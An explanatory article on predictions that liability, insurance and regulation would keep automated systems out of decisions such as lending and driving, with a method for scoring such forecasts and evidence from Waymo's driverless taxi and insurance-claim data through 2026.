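# Predictions that liability, insurance and regulation would keep AI out of high-stakes decisions, and what happened

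## What liability, insurance and regulation demand of an automated decision

An accountability barrier is a rule, a liability or an insurer's refusal that makes someone answer for a decision, and so may deter them from handing it to a machine. A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by hand. During the 2010s, many lawyers, economists, ethicists and forecasters expected accountability barriers to keep learning systems from making serious decisions on their own, such as driving a car, granting credit, choosing whom to hire, directing the police and picking targets in war.

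Forecasters care about these barriers because a machine may have an ability years before that ability affects the world. If ability were the only limit, firms would adopt a system about as fast as they could buy and install it. If a barrier holds, the effects on jobs, prices and safety arrive later than the system's abilities suggest, or in another form. Forecasters who rely only on test scores will then predict these effects too early, while those who count on a barrier that is later removed will predict them too late.

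### A refused loan

Suppose a woman in the United States applies for a loan, and the lender's software rejects her application without any employee looking at it. This is a fully automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without a person acting on the individual case. The lender is still legally responsible for the refusal, because its duties apply whatever method it uses to decide.

Most of those duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and from Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now issues under it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days after receiving her completed application to tell her the result. It must also give her the specific reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. It is not enough for the lender to say that she failed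 to reach a qualifying score or to cite its internal policies.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out how much the lender must explain. The reasons must match the factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of her car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to find the average score on each factor among applicants who only just passed, then report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

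If the lender relied on a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to another notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* lists the notice's contents: the name of the agency that supplied the report, her right to a free copy and to dispute errors, and a statement that the agency did not make the credit decision, which tells her that the lender did.

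If the lender breaks these rules, the applicant can sue within five years, alone or as part of a class action, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*. She can seek her actual losses and punitive damages, and can recover her lawyer's fees if she wins. Punitive damages are capped at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class, at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, so every lender worth more than $50 million faces the same $500,000 cap in a class action. A dozen federal bodies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement, and the Attorney General can sue over a pattern of violations. A faulty notice does not break the rule if it results from an inadvertent error. The official examples of such errors include a computer malfunction, but an error of legal judgment does not qualify. A lender could probably use this defense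 for a glitch that printed the wrong reason, but hardly for deliberately choosing a model whose reasons nobody can recover.

### Liability after the harm

Much of the lender's legal risk is after-the-fact liability, which requires no permission beforehand but imposes payment or punishment once harm has occurred. Such liability stops a deployment only if the firm foresees that someone could be harmed, trace the harm to the system, sue and have a fair chance of winning. The firm must also judge that the expected cost exceeds the gain.

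The most familiar form of liability is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor imagined a maker of fully automatic brakes that tests them only on dry roads. A person hurt in a collision on a wet road could argue that any careful maker would have foreseen rain. The injured person has to bring the claim and show what the maker did wrong, which for a learning system may mean examining how engineers trained and tested it.

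Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defect in its product. In its strict form, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness or have bought the product, so a passenger in a friend's car can sue. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes an influential summary of US law called the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. It sorts defects into three kinds, and Villasenor gave each a counterpart in vehicle software.

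- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. One car leaves the factory with a flawed prototype of the braking software in place of the tested version. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect lies in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A car that expects its driver to take over at short notice may give too little warning. Courts often apply a risk-utility test, asking whether another design would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product or adding needless cost. Some writers expected claims of this kind to keep driverless cars off the road.
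- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. Many US states extend the duty to dangers that the maker discovers after the sale.

Two limits on product liability matter for software. The Restatement's text, as reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, covers harm to persons or property, so it would ordinarily not cover a wrongly refused loan, which harms neither. It also requires the defect to exist at the time of sale or distribution, an awkward test for a product that its maker keeps updating.

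The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software sold on its own, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and a substantial later update can bring an older product under them, according to the legal commentary site Product Law Perspective (2026). The directive also allows other claims under national law, based on contract or fault, so an injured person may have a case against the firm that ran a system as well as the firm that built it.

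Discrimination claims can arise from decisions that cause no physical injury. The simpler kind, disparate treatment, alleges that a lender or employer treated someone worse because of a trait such as race. The other kind, disparate impact, alleges that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others and has no adequate business justification. Disparate impact is the more natural claim against a learning system, because even if engineers delete race from the data, an address or a work history may carry much of the same information, and the disadvantage can persist without anyone intending it. Such a claim can stop a deployment only if someone has figures on how each group fared and the firm cannot justify the gap.

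Whether a plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim depends on the statute. The US Supreme Court accepted these claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and later under the laws on age discrimination at work and on housing. It has never ruled on whether the credit statute allows them. Regulation B had allowed them since the 1970s, even against neutral factors in a credit score, until the CFPB concluded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the statute does not authorise them. That rule took effect in July 2026. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the FTC had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two civil society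 groups have challenged the credit rule in court.

### Barriers that come before the harm

An insurer has to decide whether to cover an automated system's mistakes before anything has gone wrong. It may refuse, exclude them from the policy, or charge a premium that cancels out the savings from automation. Any of these can stop a deployment, but only if the firm needs the cover because the law requires it (as nearly every US state does for cars), because customers insist on it, or because the firm isn't rich enough to absorb a large loss itself.

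Insurers set prices largely from past claims, and a new kind of machine has none. Once claims data exist, they can give insurers a reason to charge less for automation. Villasenor cited a 2012 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, of an automatic braking system on two Volvo models. On the XC60, the system cut the frequency of liability claims by 15 percent for property damage and 33 percent for bodily injury.

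Prior permission is a rule under which nobody may use a system until an authority allows it. The authority can stop a deployment by doing nothing, even if there has been no victim or lawsuit. American carmakers test their own vehicles and certify that they meet federal safety standards, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). No federal official has to approve an ordinary new model before it goes on sale, though a maker whose design cannot meet a standard needs an exemption. Under the division of labour in NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, the agency regulates the design and performance of the vehicle, while states regulate the human driver and the operation of vehicles. A state could therefore keep driverless cars off its roads even if the federal government had no objection to them.

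The legal duty to explain a decision to the person it affects could rule out a system whose owner cannot recover the reasons for its decisions. In lending, this would happen only if an applicant contested a vague or false reason, or an examiner asked the lender to show where its reasons came from. Official guidance affects how likely such challenges are. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty remained in Regulation B.

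Lastly, a law may require a person to take part. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious, with exceptions for contracts, consent and authorising laws. A data protection authority or a court has to enforce this right, usually after a complaint. Such a requirement blocks only the last step of automation, because a firm can keep its model and pay a person to review its decisions, though this slows the process. In debates about weapons, the same demand is supported by a moral argument known as the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody can fairly bear responsibility for what an autonomous machine does.

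### Degrees of automation

Whether a barrier applies often depends on how much a person still does. At the lowest degree of automation, the machine advises a person, as when a loan officer reads a score with the rest of the file and then decides. Under human sign-off, a person must approve the machine's proposed outcome before it takes effect. Under supervision with a veto, the outcome takes effect unless a person steps in. A fully automated decision requires no one to act on the case.

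Sign-off and veto both let a person reject the machine's decision, so they can look alike, but they have different results when that person does nothing. A loan application that needs sign-off stays undecided until someone signs, but under a veto the machine's refusal goes out unless someone stops it. Sign-off also takes some staff time on every case, while one supervisor with a veto can oversee thousands.

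A single firm may use several degrees of automation at once. The CFPB's commentary describes lenders that automatically refuse some applicants for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, score the rest, and pass those in a "gray band" to an employee. If the lender refuses an applicant on the score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the scored factors. If an employee refuses an applicant from the gray band, the reasons must come from both the scored factors and what the employee reviewed.

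SAE International, an engineering standards body, maintains a separate scale for driving. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. The table combines the levels' official names with the division of roles in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* and example features from a chart in SAE's magazine, *SAE Update* (2022).

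| Level | Name | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person; the system only warns or intervenes for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help in steering or in speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, with help in both | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
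| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, but the person must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within limited areas or conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, everywhere | The same taxi without the limits |

The important distinction is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the features are driver assistance, and the person is driving even with hands and feet off the controls. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the test as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Level 2 is close to supervision with a veto, because the car steers and brakes while the person watches and can override it. Human sign-off has no real counterpart in driving, because nobody could approve each turn of the wheel in time. A car with no driver,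 at level 4 or 5, makes fully automated decisions.

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may offer features at several levels. It also describes the person's intended role, not how well they perform it, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Older predictions may use a different scale. Villasenor used NHTSA's 2013 scale, which ran only from 0 to 4, with level 4 meaning full self-driving.

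For liability, the line determines whom an injured person can most easily blame. After a crash at level 2, the carmaker can point to a driver who should have been watching. If the car has no driver, the injured person has to claim against the carmaker, the company operating the car or the car's owner. The SAE levels do not settle which of them pays. Newly Possible cautions that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law than in everyday use.

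## How to state and score a prediction that a barrier will hold

Nobody can score a claim such as "liability will keep driverless cars off the road" as written, because it has no date, leaves open whether a few test cars would refute it, and combines a forecast with an explanation. Six steps make such a claim checkable. They work equally well for predictions that a barrier will give way.

### What the forecaster claimed

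Step 1 is to find the original wording and its date, because later summaries tend to drop the qualifications. People also remember failed predictions best, so a collection of famous failures will make any group of forecasters look foolish. Choosing the documents first and then scoring every prediction in them, in either direction, guards against this. For example, in January 2013 the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, a long set of excerpts on the law of driverless cars with some comments. Many of the excerpts warn of legal trouble, but one is an October 2012 press report in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected self-driving cars to be publicly available within five years. His forecast was wrong too, and a fair count includes it along with the lawyers' warnings.

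Step 2 is to separate forecasts ("will not be deployed") from advice ("should not be deployed"), because later deployment figures can't show whether the advice was good. In a column that Gwern excerpted, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the driverless car was illegal in all 50 states and that changing this would take "squadrons of lawyers". Cowen was urging politicians to clear the way, not forecasting that they would fail to. (Ryan Calo, a law scholar then at Stanford, disputed the premise, arguing that no specific law banned the cars.) Similarly, a lawyer who writes that no machine should refuse a loan without giving reasons has not predicted what lenders will do.

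Step 3 is to write down the prediction's conditions and date, or to note that it has none. Brad Templeton, who writes about robotic cars, thought it mattered little who would be liable for a crash, because car buyers would pay either way, through their insurance premiums or the price of the car. He worried about punitive damages. If driverless cars cut crashes by 80 percent but courts made each remaining crash six times as expensive, the total bill would rise by 20 percent, and the safer car would cost more to insure. Templeton's warning applies only if courts award such sums. If they never do, the warning has not been tested, and a scorer who reads it as an unconditional forecast will wrongly mark it as a failure. A prediction with no date, such as a claim that something will happen "eventually", can never be marked as a failure, even if it is wrong.

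### What happened

Step 4 is to choose a measure of deployment, preferably before looking at the results. For lending, it could be the share of applications decided with no person acting on them, and for driving, the share of trips with no driver. The usual mistake is to count pilots as deployment. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes the taxi service that Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars. Tesla promoted it as self-driving, but an employee rode in the front passenger seat to intervene. A count of "cities with a self-driving taxi service" might include Austin because of those cars, so it is better to count trips with no employee on board.

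Step 5 is to give one of four verdicts on what the barrier did to deployment.

- Blocked: at the date in question, nobody uses the fully automated form outside trials.
- Delayed: firms do use it, but they started later than they would have without the barrier.
- Reshaped: firms use the technology in a different form because of the barrier. A lender might have an employee sign off on each refusal, or choose a simpler model whose reasons it can state.
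- No visible effect: deployment went about as it would have gone anyway, or the evidence can't show a difference.

All four verdicts depend on what would have happened without the barrier. The best evidence of that comes from a neighbouring state without the rule, or from the same firms before and after the rule changed. If a case fits two verdicts, the scorer should give the one that describes the larger effect and mention the other. The verdict at this stage is a first reading of the deployment figures and may change once the scorer has looked at causes.

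Step 6 is to score the stated reason separately from the outcome. A forecaster who said that insurers would keep a machine out of use until 2020 gets the outcome right if the machine was not in use by then, even if it was unused because it didn't work. Crediting the law with a delay that immature technology caused is probably the easiest mistake to make, because either one would keep the machine out of use. The test is whether firms would have deployed the system by that date without the barrier. It helps to know whether a finished product was awaiting permission, and whether use jumped when the rule changed. If the technology wasn't ready, the barrier was never tested, and it may still hold once the technology is ready.

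### Two earlier scoring exercises

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Each prediction takes one of three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He leaves the original text unchanged and adds comments beside it. When a date arrives, he colours it to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

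He sums up the results in words and gives no overall percentage. In his eighth review, in January 2026, he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. For comparison, he keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars industry executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none of those had come true.

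In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more predictions before their dates arrived and left 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company and the market leader, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

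A "no earlier than" prediction is easy for a sceptic to get right, because it is correct if the event never happens, for whatever reason. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s. A prediction that a barrier will hold until a given year has the same form, so being right is weak evidence that the forecaster understood the barrier.

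His record also shows that a prediction is harder to score when its definitions change. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, heRecorded the result not as a plain miss but under a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but fall short of what their makers promised. In mid-2026 he relaxed the definition for his 50-city forecast to allow remote helpers, though not safety drivers in the front seats. By that standard his 2032 forecast looks about eight years too pessimistic. He could still object that Waymo picks the meeting point and rarely drops him at his own door, but a definition of "driverless" written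 in 2018 would have settled most of the argument.

The other exercise scored much older forecasts, by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, who describes it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, asked the consultancy Arb Research to do the scoring. He chose these writers because they were famous for entertaining fiction, so their fame was unlikely to depend on accurate forecasts. The team collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. It marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so the team usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones.

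The table covers predictions with horizons of at least 30 years and leaves out ambiguous ones. The last column is the first column minus the second.

| Author | All predictions | What technology could do | How technology would interact with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
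| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three writers' predictions about the economy and culture were less accurate than their predictions about what machines would be able to do, though some of the counts are small and the two kinds of prediction may differ in difficulty. A prediction that a law or an insurer will hold back a working machine is of the first kind.

The percentages also depend on choices the scorers had to make. If ambiguous predictions count as misses, Asimov's overall rate falls from 44 to 35 percent. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and the scorers first marked this correct, apparently because autopilots exist. They agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected.

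Reviewers disagree about whether these rates are good. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky agreed but admitted that he had no clear benchmark. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as the forecast that there would be no time travel, and only 1 in 17 of his difficult ones came true. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summarises a rival study by Luu, who found the record of futurists quite bad overall. Confidence also matters. Karnofsky cites an assessment of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45 percent of them accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought the two men were 90 to 95 percent sure of their forecasts, which would make them badly overconfident. For a barrier claim, a useful benchmark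 is the simple forecast that little will change in ten years, because a sceptic who does no better than that has shown little insight into the law.

### A worked example: Gwern's notes of 2013

Gwern began the notes by predicting that "the near-term future (1 decade) for autonomous cars is not that great" because of a "tangle of law & politics & insurance". In "+2 decades", driverless cars would take over odd niches where the user could ignore those issues, such as private land, warehouses and factories. Many people would still drive on ordinary roads with some automated help. In the long run driverless cars would become the norm, because none of the problems seemed fatal. Gwern was predicting a delay, but someone who remembered only the "tangle" would think the prediction was that the law would stop the cars for good.

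This is a forecast, not advice: Gwern told a reader that a sane world would adopt the cars much faster. In the same reply, Gwern said that confidence in this pessimism was not strong. The dates are loose but usable. The newest articles in the collection are from late 2012, which fits the posting date of January 2013, so the first decade ended in January 2023. The deadline for the second claim is January 2033, or 2043 if "+2 decades" means two more after the first. The forecast sets no conditions. Gwern also expected many in-between cases and admitted not knowing how to make any of it precise.

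"Not that great" doesn't specify a measure, so the scorer has to choose one. If the test is whether any member of the public could ride in a car with no driver, Gwern was wrong, because a few driverless taxis were carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco by January 2023. The share of trips with no driver is closer to what Gwern seems to have meant, and by that measure the forecast was right. Even in August 2025, Waymo had only about 1,800 cars in its five cities, according to an estimate that Brooks quotes. The United States has roughly 260 million cars, so Waymo's made up fewer than one in 100,000. A taxi makes more trips than a private car, but not nearly enough to change the result.

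On these figures alone, the first reading would be "delayed", but the evidence on causes doesn't support attributing the delay to the law. Carmakers and technology firms missed their own target dates, and Brooks attributes this to self-driving being much harder than everyone believed. Sven Beiker of Stanford, quoted in Gwern's own excerpts, had said that technical challenges put fully autonomous cars two decades away. Problems continued even where the law let the cars operate. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

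There is some evidence for Gwern's reason. Brooks reports that Tesla apparently could not get permits in 2025 to run even a supervised service in several cities where it wanted to expand. But this happened after the decade ended, and Tesla's cars still carried safety staff in Austin. Mobile robots now work in warehouses, and Brooks has a company that supplies them without remote operators. Their success bears on Gwern's forecast about niches, but it fits both explanations, because road law hardly matters inside a warehouse and a warehouse is also a much simpler place for a machine than a city street.

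| Gwern's claim | Due | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little progress on the roads within a decade | January 2023 | Right, by share of trips | Not supported; immature technology explains most of it |
| Driverless vehicles in niches, with many people still driving on ordinary roads | January 2033 | Open; taxis on public streets have already gone beyond the niches | Open |
| Driverless cars as the norm in the long run | None | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

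So for the first decade, the verdict on law, politics and insurance changes from "delayed" to "no visible effect" on the national total. Comparing individual states could still reveal delays that don't show in that total.

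## Driving: the prediction that liability would stop driverless cars

In the notes, Gwern blamed law, politics and insurance together, but some lawyers of the time focused on one mechanism, the cost of lawsuits after crashes. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Rachel Lindor, a law graduate finishing a medical degree, set it out as a chain of steps in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012). They argued that liability could keep a driverless car off the market even if it crashed less often than human drivers do.

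### How a safer car could lose in court

The argument begins with blame shifting from drivers to carmakers. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes. The driver was the primary cause of 5,096 of them and the vehicle of 130. If nobody is driving, most crashes will involve something the car did or failed to do. Injured people, including those in the other car, will usually sue the carmaker, because it has the money and is responsible for the finished product.

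A carmaker could therefore face more claims even as the roads became safer. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and carmakers have to pay for two of them. If driverless cars cut the total to 20 but carmakers have to pay for 15, crashes fall by 80 percent while the number carmakers pay for rises more than sevenfold.

Most claims would allege a design defect, so a court would ask whether another design could have prevented the crash at reasonable cost. Engineers can prepare a car for the situations they foresee, so the remaining crashes will mostly come from situations they missed. After a crash, an expert witness can nearly always name a small software change that would have prevented it. The court would then compare the car with a slightly better version of itself rather than with a human driver. Because the change would seem to cost little compared with a death, Marchant and Lindor expected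 the manufacturer to lose that argument almost every time. They thought its defence would be much stronger if the crash came from a trade-off inherent in the safer automated design.

Marchant and Lindor also doubted that a good overall safety record would persuade a jury. In the 1990s, General Motors defended pickup trucks with fuel tanks outside the frame by arguing the trucks were at least as safe overall as most other vehicles. One jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. They also cite research on "betrayal aversion", people's strong reaction when a safety device itself causes harm.

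The idea that lawsuits can threaten a useful product was plausible. Congress limited liability for childhood vaccines in 1986 because it feared that suppliers would go out of business. It did the same for small aircraft in 1994, when much of that industry risked bankruptcy. Marchant and Lindor suggested similar protection for driverless cars if liability became a serious enough problem.

Their forecast is weaker than their title suggests. They wrote that liability "may be a barrier that blocks the introduction" of the technology if courts give makers little credit for overall safety and if the cars have "a significant rate of failure", which they thought likely, at least in the first years. They gave no date. Scoring the forecast without the "may" and the two conditions would misrepresent what they claimed.

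Marchant took a harder line in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, a 2020 paper written with the computer scientist Rida Bazzi. They called makers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. They added that makers might lose lawsuits even when someone else caused the crash. A driverless car can detect more than a person can, so a plaintiff can argue that it should have avoided almost any collision. They also expected jurors to be especially harsh on exotic AI technology, and punitive damages to be larger and more frequent than in earlier car cases.

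### Why others expected the courts to cope

In a 2014 paper for Brookings, John Villasenor applied the same legal doctrines and reached the opposite forecast, that liability would not slow or prevent access to driverless cars. He wrote that the legal concerns "can be addressed without delaying consumer access". He argued that earlier automation, such as electronic stability control, had not raised liability questions that courts couldn't resolve. Stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding, and NHTSA estimated that it saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010. Villasenor opposed broad new laws to protect manufacturers because he thought the threat of lawsuits gave them a strong reason to build safe cars.

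Villasenor wrote that full self-driving would take many years to become widespread, but he predicted that liability law would not cause the delay. A slow rollout therefore doesn't contradict his forecast.

Brad Templeton argues that buyers pay for crashes one way or another in *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars* (2012), his account of a conference held by the law review that published Marchant and Lindor. If makers add the cost of liability to the price of the car, the shift of blame in Marchant and Lindor's first step mostly changes how buyers pay for crashes. Marchant and Lindor's answer was that buyers undervalue products that reduce future risks, so some would balk at the higher price even if it saved them money later.

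Neither side disputed that makers would pay for more crashes. They disagreed about whether jury awards would make each crash so expensive that the total cost rose. The answer depends on how often the cars crash and how much each crash costs the company, and by 2026 there was evidence on both.

### Driverless taxis by late 2026

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded the service to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. By June 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026).

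California has the most detailed figures because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) makes operators report every quarter. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, using CPUC data compiled by the website Robotaxi Tracker. That is about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier. Rides had fallen in early summer, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. Remote staff still helped the cars about four times for every 100 rides.

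Other companies are far behind. Amazon's Zoox completed 13,386 California trips in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, and those rides were free. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, a newsletter article from August, reports that Zoox began charging for rides that month, starting in Las Vegas. Tesla carries passengers in California under the kind of permit limousine firms hold, and a CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there. In China, the technology company Baidu began charging in 2022 for rides in cars with no one at the wheel.

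So liability had not blocked driverless taxis in the United States, but private buyers have not had the same access to self-driving cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), vehicles at level 3, which can drive themselves until they ask a person to take over, are very rare, and level 5 vehicles do not exist. Marchant and Lindor's argument probably applies more strongly to private cars, because a carmaker has to cover a lifetime of legal risk in one sale price, while a taxi operator can recover its legal costs from every fare and keeps control of its cars' maintenance and software. But the technology may also not be ready for private buyers, and it is hard to tell how much of the delay is due to liability.

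### What the crashes cost

The best evidence on liability costs comes from insurance claims. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes how the company and Swiss Re, a large firm that insures other insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The researchers counted liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for harm they blame on the insured car, over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver. They then estimated how many claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance in the same areas, using Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

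Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 78, and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had 26. To turn these counts into a cost per mile, suppose the average property claim costs $6,000 and the average injury claim $30,000, which are round figures chosen for illustration.

| | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 |
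| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 |
| Total cost | $114,000 | $1,248,000 |
| Cost per mile | 0.45 cents | 4.9 cents |

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California cars drove about eight miles for every ride, including the miles with no passenger. At these rates, liability would cost about 4 cents a ride for Waymo and 40 cents for human drivers covering the same distance. Even if juries awarded more against a rich company than against a motorist, as Marchant and Lindor would argue, and each injury claim against Waymo cost ten times as much, liability would cost Waymo 2.6 cents a mile, about half the figure for human drivers.

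The counts are small, and both injury claims were still open when Waymo published them, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If Waymo's cars averaged seven injury claims over that distance, which is still far below 26, a count of two or fewer would occur only about 3 percent of the time. Waymo's part in the study is a bigger concern, because the company had an interest in the result.

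The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, later made its own comparison. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily. Other operators don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

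The IIHS reduction is smaller than the one in the Swiss Re study, perhaps because IIHS counted crashes regardless of fault. In many crashes, another vehicle hits the driverless car. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, Teoh and colleagues (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked only at the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data, and so could cover all the companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them.

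The first step of Marchant and Lindor's argument was to assume that only the maker would be to blame for most crashes, with the other car's driver at fault only in exceptional cases. But most cars still have human drivers, so someone else is often to blame. Marchant and Bazzi would reply that people will sue the maker anyway, but the low number of claims against Waymo suggests that this had not happened often by 2024.

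### Setting a premium with little history

An insurer that wants to cover driverless cars has to set a price from a short record. The standard method is to combine a city's own record with the average for all cities. The weight on the city's own record is Z = w/(w + K), where w is the amount of driving there and K is larger when the city's figures are noisy and smaller when cities truly differ. With no driving, Z is zero and the insurer uses only the average for all cities. Z approaches 1 as the amount of driving increases.

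Suppose a city has had two claims per million miles, the average across cities is four, and Z, the weight given to the city's own record, is 0.3. The insurer would then expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 claims per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimated weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for Waymo from 648 crashes in four cities. So even where the cars had driven for years, less than half of the estimate should come from the city's own record. Software updates make the estimate harder because each one may change the risk, whereas human drivers as a group change slowly.

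These difficulties make premiums uncertain, but the cars can still be insured. Waymo has been carrying passengers under CPUC rules that include insurance requirements. In Waymo's announcement of the Swiss Re study, the head of a syndicate at the insurance market Lloyd's of London praised the results. Insurers have not refused to cover driverless taxis the way some now refuse to cover AI in other businesses.

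Templeton had pointed out a narrower insurance problem. Under Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, insurers must base car premiums mainly on the driver's record, miles driven and years of driving experience. A bad driver who bought a driverless car might therefore get little discount for it. Nobody can test this until such cars are on sale.

Average claims also leave out what worried Templeton most, a huge punitive award. By the table's figures, Waymo saves about 4.5 cents a mile compared with human drivers, or roughly $6 million a year in California at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A single $100 million award would cancel more than 16 years of those savings, or add about $6 to every California ride for a year. Waymo, which raised $16 billion in February 2026, could survive that, but a small company might not. The liability system may therefore affect which firms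 can run driverless cars more than whether any firm does.

### Uber, Cruise and Tesla in the courts and before regulators

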